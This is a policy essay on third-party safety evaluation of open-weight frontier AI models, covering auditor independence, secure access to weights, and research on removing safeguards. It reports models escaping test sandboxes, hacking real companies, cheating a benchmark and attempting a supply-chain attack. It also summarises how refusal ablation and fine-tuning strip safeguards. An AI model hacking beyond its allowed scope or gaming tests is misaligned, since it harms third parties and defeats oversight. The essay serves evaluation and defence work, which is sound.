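The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs). Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes how the scheme would work:

1. Licensing: a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, with 180 days to do so, and would then license them.
2. Hiring: each very large frontier developer, the bill's top tier, would have to retain an IVO.
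3. Assessment: the IVO would judge, on a continuing basis, whether the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigations are adequate. They are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons, certain harmful acts by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control.
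4. Access: the IVO could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. It could subcontract specialised parts of the work but would stay responsible for all of it.
5. Referral: an IVO that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order.
6. Oversight: the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the IVO market and on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry.

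A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

The IVO assesses a developer's precautions, not each release, so it could approve them in January and the developer could publish a new model's weights in March without any outsider having run the model. This is defensible for hosted models, because many of the precautions stay in place after launch and the IVO keeps monitoring them, but with open-weight models many of the precautions stop mattering once the weights are released.

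The 72-hour rule has the same problem. If an IVO reaches its conclusion on Monday and refers the model on Thursday, the developer may have uploaded the weights on Tuesday. A developer could still withdraw a hosted model at that point, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

Under the standard of adequacy, a private firm would also have to decide whether a model's benefits justify some chance of mass death. An elected government should make that decision. A lab is better suited to reporting what a model can do and how confident the lab is in the result.

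The developer would "retain" its IVO, which apparently means choosing and paying it, and the summary doesn't provide for anyone else to do either. The GAO's yearly report might reveal that IVOs had become too friendly with their clients, but only after it had happened.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on this arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's air and water. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which four economists worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement.

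They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put about half, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
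- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants kept the old system, but late in the second year the researchers had the colleges back-check some of them too. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what it would cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

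Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the normal spread between readings. The estimate drops to 0.14 or 0.11 after capping the most extreme readings, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were also the ones most likely to lose their electricity or face closure if the regulator learned how much they polluted. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

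Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, we cannot tell from the trial how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to issue guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

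### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators have an incentive similar to that of the Gujarati pollution auditors, although nothing suggests that the evaluators invent results. Developers may not rehire a testing lab that gets a reputation for alarming reports. A lab can be lenient without lying, for example by stopping when the budget runs out, choosing the easier version of a test, or describing a worrying result as inconclusive.

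Back-checks should work better for AI models than for factories, because a model's weights are a fixed file and a second team can test exactly the same one. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker can get different readings.

Paying for accuracy is harder because a model's score depends heavily on how skilfully the tester sets up the task, whereas Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it. A very good lab might find a dangerous ability that the back-checkers missed, and the Gujarat formula would count this as an error. An AI version should penalise a lab only for missing an ability that the back-check found. It should also recheck any ability that only the lab found, in case the lab made a mistake.

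The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year. An AI mandate might have only two or three qualified labs for a given risk, so a developer could easily guess which one it would get. Random assignment would still be worthwhile, because no lab could win more mandated work by being lenient. But a lab would still have a reason to be lenient if it sells data or advice to the developer, or if its staff hope to work there. Scale AI, for example, should not assess a Meta model even if it is randomly assigned to.

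In the trial, about 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, under either set of rules, and the dirtiest plants under the old rules seem to have been especially likely to skip it. A developer that expects a bad result has the same temptation to release a model untested, so better evaluators will not help unless the consequences of skipping the test are worse than those of failing it.

### What accreditation would examine

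Accreditation, a formal check that a lab is fit to do the work, can establish that the lab is competent, but it does not remove a paying client's influence. Gujarat already accredited its auditors. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, had to recertify every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even with these rules, nearly a third of the readings were false.

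It is still necessary, because random assignment is only safe if every lab in the pool can do the job. An accreditor for open-weight testing would examine at least the following:

- whether the staff have the right skills for each risk, since a good hacking lab may know nothing about viruses
- whether the lab's methods are sound and another team can reproduce its results
- whether it can protect unreleased weights from theft
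- who owns it, who pays it, and where its staff worked before
- how well it performs on a model whose abilities the accreditor already knows

An accreditor would learn the most about a lab by testing whether it can find a hidden dangerous skill, which paperwork cannot show. The accreditor could train a model to have a specific dangerous skill and to refuse requests to use it, then see whether the lab finds the skill.

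The fullest proposal for AI is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues. It recommends a tiered accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving in either direction between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's. Companies would get a formal chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions.

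Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about one particular system. At the highest, the auditor has seen enough to rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible. A mandate could usefully adopt this idea by requiring evaluators to state in every clearance how much they took on trust.

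Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the accountants of US listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit with the power to revoke accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Duflo and colleagues note that the accounting board decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, which leaves a gap in the model. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but they do not choose one in their main recommendations.

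Several of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might well seek accreditation. This potential conflict of interest is hard to avoid in such a small field, but people outside the field should help write the rules. The paper covers only models whose weights are kept private. Its rules on independence and accreditation transfer easily to open-weight models, but its rules on monitoring a company's deployed systems would cover much less once the weights are released.

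### Splitting the work

A law can use both government and private evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, fund them with industry fees, and act as a neutral party in assigning them to audits. Developers would no longer pick their own assessors, which would fix the part of the FRONTIER Act that the Gujarat results call into question. The proposed fees are opt-in, but a mandate would have to make them compulsory, because the developers with the most to hide would otherwise stay out.

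The clearinghouse could be combined with a division by type of risk. CAISI, with experts from other agencies, would test whether models can help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, where secret knowledge matters most. Accredited labs, assigned at random from those without a conflict of interest, would test for everything else except hacking, which the two could share. The labs could run the ordinary hacking tests, which they are good at, and the government could add the classified benchmark that the NSA runs.

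Splitting the work this way seems better than giving either side all of it. CAISI's small staff would do the work that others can't easily do, and an official who wanted to hide bad results about a model would control only part of the evidence. CAISI could also recheck a random sample of the labs' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, which would take far less effort than testing every model itself. UK AISI, which has no stake in American politics, could recheck the weapons tests if the two governments agreed to share the models and the secrets involved.

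An accredited lab and CAISI will sometimes disagree. Suppose the lab reports that a model cannot complete an attack on a simulated network, but CAISI rechecks the model and gets it to complete the attack in two of ten runs. The law should count the successful runs if a third team can reproduce them on the same weights, because a failed attempt may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. The same rule should apply when the lab finds the danger and CAISI does not. CAISI could then overturn the finding only by showing that the lab's result is invalid, not because the White House asked it to.

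## How could evaluators get unreleased weights without leaking them?

If an accredited lab, CAISI and sometimes a third team must all test the same weights, several organisations will handle a model before anyone knows whether it is safe to publish. A leak from any of them would make the weights public regardless of what the tests found.

In 2023, Meta sent LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protections. LLaMA was not especially dangerous, but if a dangerous model leaked this way during an evaluation, the evaluator's findings would come too late to stop the weights from spreading.

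### What needs protecting, and for how long

Most research on evaluators' access concerns hosted models, whose developers want to keep the weights secret for as long as the weights have commercial value. A developer that plans to release its weights next month has much less to lose from theft, because anyone will be able to download them on release day if the model is cleared.

Some material stays sensitive after that. A developer could train its next model on the evaluator's test questions, and a malicious user could reuse the training examples that brought out harmful abilities. The evaluator may also hold a version of the model that it deliberately made dangerous, and it should destroy that version whatever the evaluation's result.

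If the model fails, the weights need protection for much longer. The developer may also decide to offer hosted access instead, which makes the weights an ordinary trade secret. An evaluator cannot know the result in advance, so it has to guard every model as if it will fail. The public has more at stake than a developer that was going to publish anyway, which is a reason for the law to set the security standard instead of leaving it to the developer's contract with the evaluator.

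### What each level of access allows

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it with three access levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What this allows it to test |
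|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send queries and read the answers and reasoning, switch filters on and off, use a version without trained-in refusals | What the model can do as supplied, and how easily a user can talk it past its refusals |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data, change how it picks each word, see the probabilities it gives to possible words | Whether more training brings out harmful abilities, with more precise scores from fewer runs |
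| AL3 ("white-box") | Read and change the model's internal calculations, fine-tune it towards any goal the evaluator can express as a formula | Attacks on the model's inner workings, and searches for hidden skills or deliberate underperformance |

Even AL3 may not give the evaluator a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer deep access through a software interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but include full permission to read and change the weights in the third. A law that required only "AL3" would therefore leave open the most sensitive question, which is how much access to the weights the evaluator gets.

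Querying alone cannot support a test that changes the weights. In fine-tuning, a computer runs a training example through the model, measures the error in its answer, and works out how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts every weight slightly:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

It repeats this for many examples. Someone who can only send text and read the reply does not have the quantity in brackets and cannot store the new weight, so even a million queries would leave the model unchanged.

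The version without refusals, which a developer can supply at AL1, is a partial substitute. Evaluators can use it to test the model's existing knowledge, but not what the model could learn from a few thousand examples of laboratory work on viruses. They also have to trust that the developer removed the refusals thoroughly. Charnock and colleagues note that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for models that users can modify, such as open-weight ones. Adversarial fine-tuning, which measures how dangerous an ill-intentioned user could make a model, therefore requires at least AL2. There is also a good case for AL3, because everyone who downloads the weights will be able to do everything it allows.

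Deep access is of little use if evaluators don't have enough time. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given more than 20 days. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Commercial testing can be even faster. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several leading developers, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours.

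### Four places to run the test

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to load the model onto its own servers and give the evaluator temporary accounts, or desks in its office. The evaluator runs its tests and takes away the scores, and then the accounts expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the most sensitive material, in which only part of an audit team sees it, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

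Testing the model on the developer's servers creates no new copy of the weights, but it leaves the developer in control of the test. The developer could read the questions as they arrive. It could also substitute a weaker model, and the evaluator would see only a low score. There is no evidence that developers do this, but a mandate has to work even for the developer with the strongest reason to cheat. CAISI also could not run classified questions about nerve agents on a company's server unless the company had the right clearances.

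A supervised fine-tuning service also lets the evaluator change the model. The evaluator uploads its training examples, the developer's computers train a copy, and the evaluator queries the altered copy until the developer deletes it. Companies have let outside testers fine-tune models before, and Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for leading developers today.

But the developer would then hold the training examples, and a collection written to bring out weapons knowledge is itself partly a manual. The service might also filter out the most harmful examples or stop the training early, which would make the model look safer than it is. An evaluator could hide some invented facts among the examples and later ask the altered model about them. If the model had not learned them, the training had not run properly. This check would miss a filter that removed only the dangerous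 examples.

Transferring the weights to a government facility solves most of these problems, but it creates a second copy in a place that foreign spies know is worth breaking into. The developer encrypts the file and sends it. Staff at the facility confirm that the file's fingerprint matches the developer's submission, load it onto machines with no internet connection, and test and alter the model. Afterwards they erase their copies, perhaps keeping one under seal for a recheck. The developer never sees the tests, and the evaluator can do anything that a future downloader could.

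It also takes a lot of hardware. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the facility would need at least ten of them just to load GLM-5's 744 gigabytes of weights. A common rule of thumb for fine-tuning all of a model's weights is 16 bytes per weight, to leave room for the intermediate numbers:

744 billion weights × 16 bytes ≈ 11,900 gigabytes ≈ 150 chips

Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far fewer chips, but an evaluator limited to them could miss what a well-funded attacker would find.

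A secure enclave is designed to let the developer and evaluator use the same machine without either seeing what the other has put in. Both send their material to the enclave, which runs the test, releases the agreed results, and then erases everything.

| | Who could copy the weights | Who can see the tests | Who could falsify the result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines | Only the developer, unless someone abuses an evaluator's account | Evaluator and developer | Developer, by connecting a different model | Developer's staff time |
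| Fine-tuning service | Only the developer, with the same exception | Evaluator and developer, including the training examples | Developer, by filtering the examples or training too little | Running the service, and computing for every attempt |
| Government facility | Facility staff, and anyone who breaks in | Evaluator | Evaluator | Chips, a secure site and cleared staff |
| Secure enclave | Only the developer, unless the hardware or the approved software fails | Evaluator | Neither, if both have checked the software | Legal agreements and code review |

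Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, partly because an intruder could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. But their ratings are for hosted models. In a test before an open release, the evaluator alters a spare copy and the developer publishes its own original. As long as nothing the evaluator has touched goes back to the developer, this danger largely disappears and theft is the main risk left.

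### How an enclave proves what it ran

An enclave relies on secrets that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works, roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip unique secret numbers, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
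2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. An employee of the cloud company who examined the memory would see only scrambled data. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs the list of hashes. This signed report is the basis of remote attestation, by which people elsewhere can verify what a machine is running.
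4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to. They also check that the report contains a random number they have just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. Only then does the developer send the weights and the evaluator send the tests, both through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

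The enclave's report has to include a hash of the weights to prove which model ran in addition to which software. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, because after release anyone could hash the published file and compare the two, which outsiders cannot do with a hosted model.

Attestation shows that the enclave is running the agreed software, but that software might still have a security flaw. Both sides therefore have to read the code, which is a problem if some of it is secret. Software from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for this kind of work, partly solves this. It can let one side hide parts of its code from the other, while checking that the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out. Everyone must still trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company will not collude.

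### What the enclave trials have shown

OpenMined ran its first trial with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, and neither side risked anything valuable. GPT-2, which anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's confidential tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could not see the dataset but could see the code that fed it into the model.

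The first trial with real secrets came in August 2026, when Google put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small hosted model, into an enclave on its own cloud. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested the model without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their prompts. One set of prompts, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another set.

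This is progress, but the trial was easier than a mandated test of an open-weight model would be. The evaluators only sent prompts and did no fine-tuning. The model ran on a single H100, while GLM-5 would need at least ten. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had already warned that when many chips work together, the timing of the traffic between them could reveal information about the model. Such a leak matters less if the model's design will be public in a month anyway, but researchers have also found ways to extract data from earlier enclaves. The claim that enclaves slow a computation by less than 5% comes from Nvidia, and neither trial measured the slowdown.

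In its own test, Google also owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report. Some of its software was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering to replace, so the evaluators accepted code that they could not fully inspect. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose all of this in *Double Blind Evals*. A mandate could avoid most of these problems by using a cloud company with no stake in the result. Proprietary code should also be less of an obstacle, since developers of open-weight models usually publish the software needed to run them.

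CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on March 27, 2026, to work on confidential testing, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), which reported no results. If that work produces an enclave that can fine-tune a large model, it would probably be the best of the four arrangements. Until someone demonstrates one, the government facility is the safer choice for a high-risk model, because it is the only other arrangement in which the developer cannot influence the result.

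### How secure a test site should be

Some rules of this kind already exist for hosted models. Axios reported that under the unpublished White House framework, the government would limit employees' access to submitted models, store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review, which makes it harder to limit the number of people with access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final one.

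The usual yardstick for such measures is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers
- SL5: those same states' top-priority operations

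The framework's rules resemble RAND's advice to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems and let few people access them. It is unclear from the rules what security level the government's storage would meet, because that depends on details such as how staff gain access and what the machines connect to. Logs cannot undo a leak, but they may deter theft and can be used to identify a thief.

An evaluator should be at least as secure as the developer, or else the test makes theft easier. SL3 seems a sensible minimum, since it covers both disgruntled employees and criminal gangs. A model that looks likely to fail a weapons test should have SL4 protection, because a foreign government might want it badly. The risk of theft also rises on the day of an adverse finding, because would-be thieves learn that the model is worth stealing. By then the evaluator should have erased its working copies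 and moved any sealed copy to its most secure storage.

Few private labs could afford that. A law could instead have the government or a neutral host run one well-defended site where any accredited lab can test the weights. A second team could then recheck a result without the weights leaving the site. Each lab's accounts would expire when its test ended, as Hurel and colleagues recommend. The host would have to keep each lab's tests secret from the other labs. A single site would also be a more attractive target, but defending one site well is probably easier than defending six.

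### Keeping the model inside

Test sites have to contain the model as well as keep intruders out. A mistake by the testing firm Irregular let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 break into another company's systems. Irregular had failed to block internet access because of what Meta called a "misconfiguration", and the model exploited a security flaw to get in, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioning Meta's safeguards. When Meta disclosed the break-in on August 5, 2026, the model had been publicly available for nearly four weeks. Meta did not name the model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

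Irregular traces this disclosure and similar ones by its other customers to one test scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular invented a name for the company and gave the models addresses for it inside a simulated network, but the name matched a real website. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real website, and some of them extracted passwords and got into a live database. Irregular did not say which customer's model did what.

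Anthropic, whose models caused four of these incidents, reported that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. Its models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Similarly, an evaluator who uses adversarial fine-tuning deliberately creates a model that has hacking skills and no refusals.

Irregular's mistakes were basic but hard to notice. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary security software was little help because it flags nearly everything a model does in a hacking test. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that the companies had not been watching their models in real time.

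Osmonbekov also describes a case in which two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. In October 2026, the UK government's AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain during one of the institute's tests. According to MacCarthy, the model had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

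The worst escape by an unreleased open-weight model would be to copy its own weights to an outside server. No evaluator seems to have reported this, but a test site would hold both a model skilled at hacking and the weights it could steal. The machines that store the weights should therefore be separate from the simulated network that the model attacks, with only text passing between them. The evaluator should also be able to cut that link immediately.

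The obvious precaution is to remove internet access. Irregular has done this for the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). But Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. An evaluator can recover some of that realism with a stored copy of useful websites and with invented companies whose addresses end in ".test", which nobody can register on the real internet. A model might detect from such an address that it is being tested and behave differently. For a mandated test of a model without safeguards, losing some realism is better than risking another break-in, and the evaluator can report that the model might do better with live access.

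## What happens to safeguards once people can change the weights?

Letting an evaluator alter a model requires a secure site, many chips and precautions against the altered model escaping. This is worthwhile only if the altered model can be more dangerous than the one the developer submitted. In the main published experiments it usually was, often after very little extra training. The most resistant models so far never learned the dangerous material, though even they had a weakness.

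### Ways to change a model

Anyone who has the weights can change a model in several ways:

- Fine-tuning can change both what the model is willing to do and what it is able to do.
- Weight editing changes the numbers directly, without training. One version, refusal ablation, finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing and alters the weights so that the pattern no longer appears.
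- Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it produces an answer.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- Compression removes some weights or rounds them off so that the model fits on a smaller computer. People mostly do this to save memory, but it can weaken safeguards as a side effect.

Researchers have mostly tested tamper-resistant safeguards against fine-tuning, according to Casper and colleagues, so much less is known about how well the safeguards withstand merging or compression.

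Tampering is already common. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A malicious user may not need to know how to alter a model, because someone else has often done it and shared the result.

Safeguards can also fail by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes weakens refusals, so a hospital that trains a model on its own records could make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

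Changing the weights can expose an ability the model already has or add one it lacks. Removing refusals only exposes existing abilities. Adding an ability takes training data on the subject, and the amount depends on how much of the subject the model's earlier training covered.

### What refusals hide

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ability a model's refusals hide, using Meta's Llama-3 models (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion). The researchers work at FAR.AI, one of the organisations that later tested Inkling.

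Dombrowski and colleagues gave each model two tests. The first measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless, but people with dangerous expertise would tend to know the answers. The second measured compliance, the share of openly harmful requests (including 283 about biological weapons) that the model went along with. The researchers then removed the safeguards, either by refusal ablation or by fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers, and repeated both tests.

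They combined the two results into one number:

effective dangerous capability = knowledge score × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference between this number after the safeguards are gone and before.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests about biology. The altered versions complied with up to 95%. Their knowledge scores hardly changed, so the original models already had the knowledge, but their refusals kept users from getting it.

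The gap grew with size because larger models know more. On the biology questions, the smallest Llama scored about 55% and the largest about 85%. Suppose for simplicity that both comply with 5% of requests before tampering and 95% after it:

1 billion weights: (0.55 × 0.95) − (0.55 × 0.05) ≈ 0.50

405 billion weights: (0.85 × 0.95) − (0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77

These two models would score 0.03 and 0.04 as shipped, so an evaluator who tested only those versions would rate them about equally safe. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

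The method of tampering mattered too. Fine-tuning typically made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though larger models suffered less. Refusal ablation, which needs no training, did almost no damage. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning might therefore conclude that removing safeguards ruins a model, when refusal ablation would have left it almost intact.

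The absolute scores are less trustworthy than the comparison. A model that knew nothing and never refused would get 25% right by guessing, giving it a "dangerous capability" of 0.25. The test is also easy to game. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, which makes the smallest Llama's 55% look less impressive. Guiding someone through growing a virus also takes much more than knowing facts about viruses.

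Some models' refusals hide little of what the models can do. NIST reported that when UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten runs and reached step 17 on average. Removing its refusals would probably have changed these results little. The assessment did not include fine-tuning, so it did not measure how much someone could improve the model's hacking ability.

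### Knowledge that seemed to be gone

Refusals leave a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so researchers have looked for ways to remove it. Unlearning methods train a finished model until it does badly on questions about a dangerous subject but keeps its other abilities. Circuit breaking, for example, disrupts the model's internal activity when the subject comes up.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge really goes away. They used eight such methods to produce 65 versions of one model, Llama-3-8B, and attacked each version in 11 ways, five using only cleverly written prompts and six tampering with the model. The table gives scores on the biology part of WMDP for the original model and the best version from each of four methods.

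| Version | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of written answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

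Someone testing the circuit-breaking version through hosted access would have seen it score barely better than guessing, and the best prompts would have added only two points. Tampering added 40 points, which brought the score almost back to its level before the safeguard was added. Only Tamper Attack Resistance held up well against tampering, but the model trained with it could hardly write a coherent answer.

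The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. So little training can't teach a model a branch of biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived. Some of the recovery may be test-taking skill, since a model can gain points by picking the longest answer, but that can't explain scores of 66% or 71%.

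Che and colleagues also found that tampering gives a cautious estimate of what prompts alone could bring out. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. When UK AISI tried its own unpublished prompt attacks, fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65. Tampering is therefore useful for testing hosted models as well, since nobody can foresee every prompt that users will invent. The five exceptions are a reason to keep using prompt attacks too. These results all come from versions of one fairly small model, and other models may behave differently.

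Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern in the wider research. The inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps. A step usually covers several examples, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The inventors may have missed these attacks because it is hard to think of ways to break your own work, but their results are still a poor basis for clearing a model for release.

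### Leaving the knowledge out

A model can't recover knowledge it never had. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged any document containing at least two suspicious terms. The strict version of the filter deleted every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. A looser version, used in the last phase of training, ran the flagged documents through a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering increased training compute by less than 1%, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

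O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models were substantially resistant, withstanding more than ten times as much training as models with the best earlier defences.

A second experiment tested whether the models lacked the dangerous knowledge or still contained it in suppressed form. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which should teach a model very little about biological threats. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, which means the knowledge it suppressed had still been there.

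How much protection this offers depends on the attacker. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would add very little to that cost. They think good training data could be the main obstacle. Their attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, part of a project that cost its creators more than $200,000, and a collection with real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to assemble. That difficulty might stop an individual or a small group, but a government could afford to build such a collection. The work also has to be done only once if whoever does it shares the resulting model.

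Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model the information along with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

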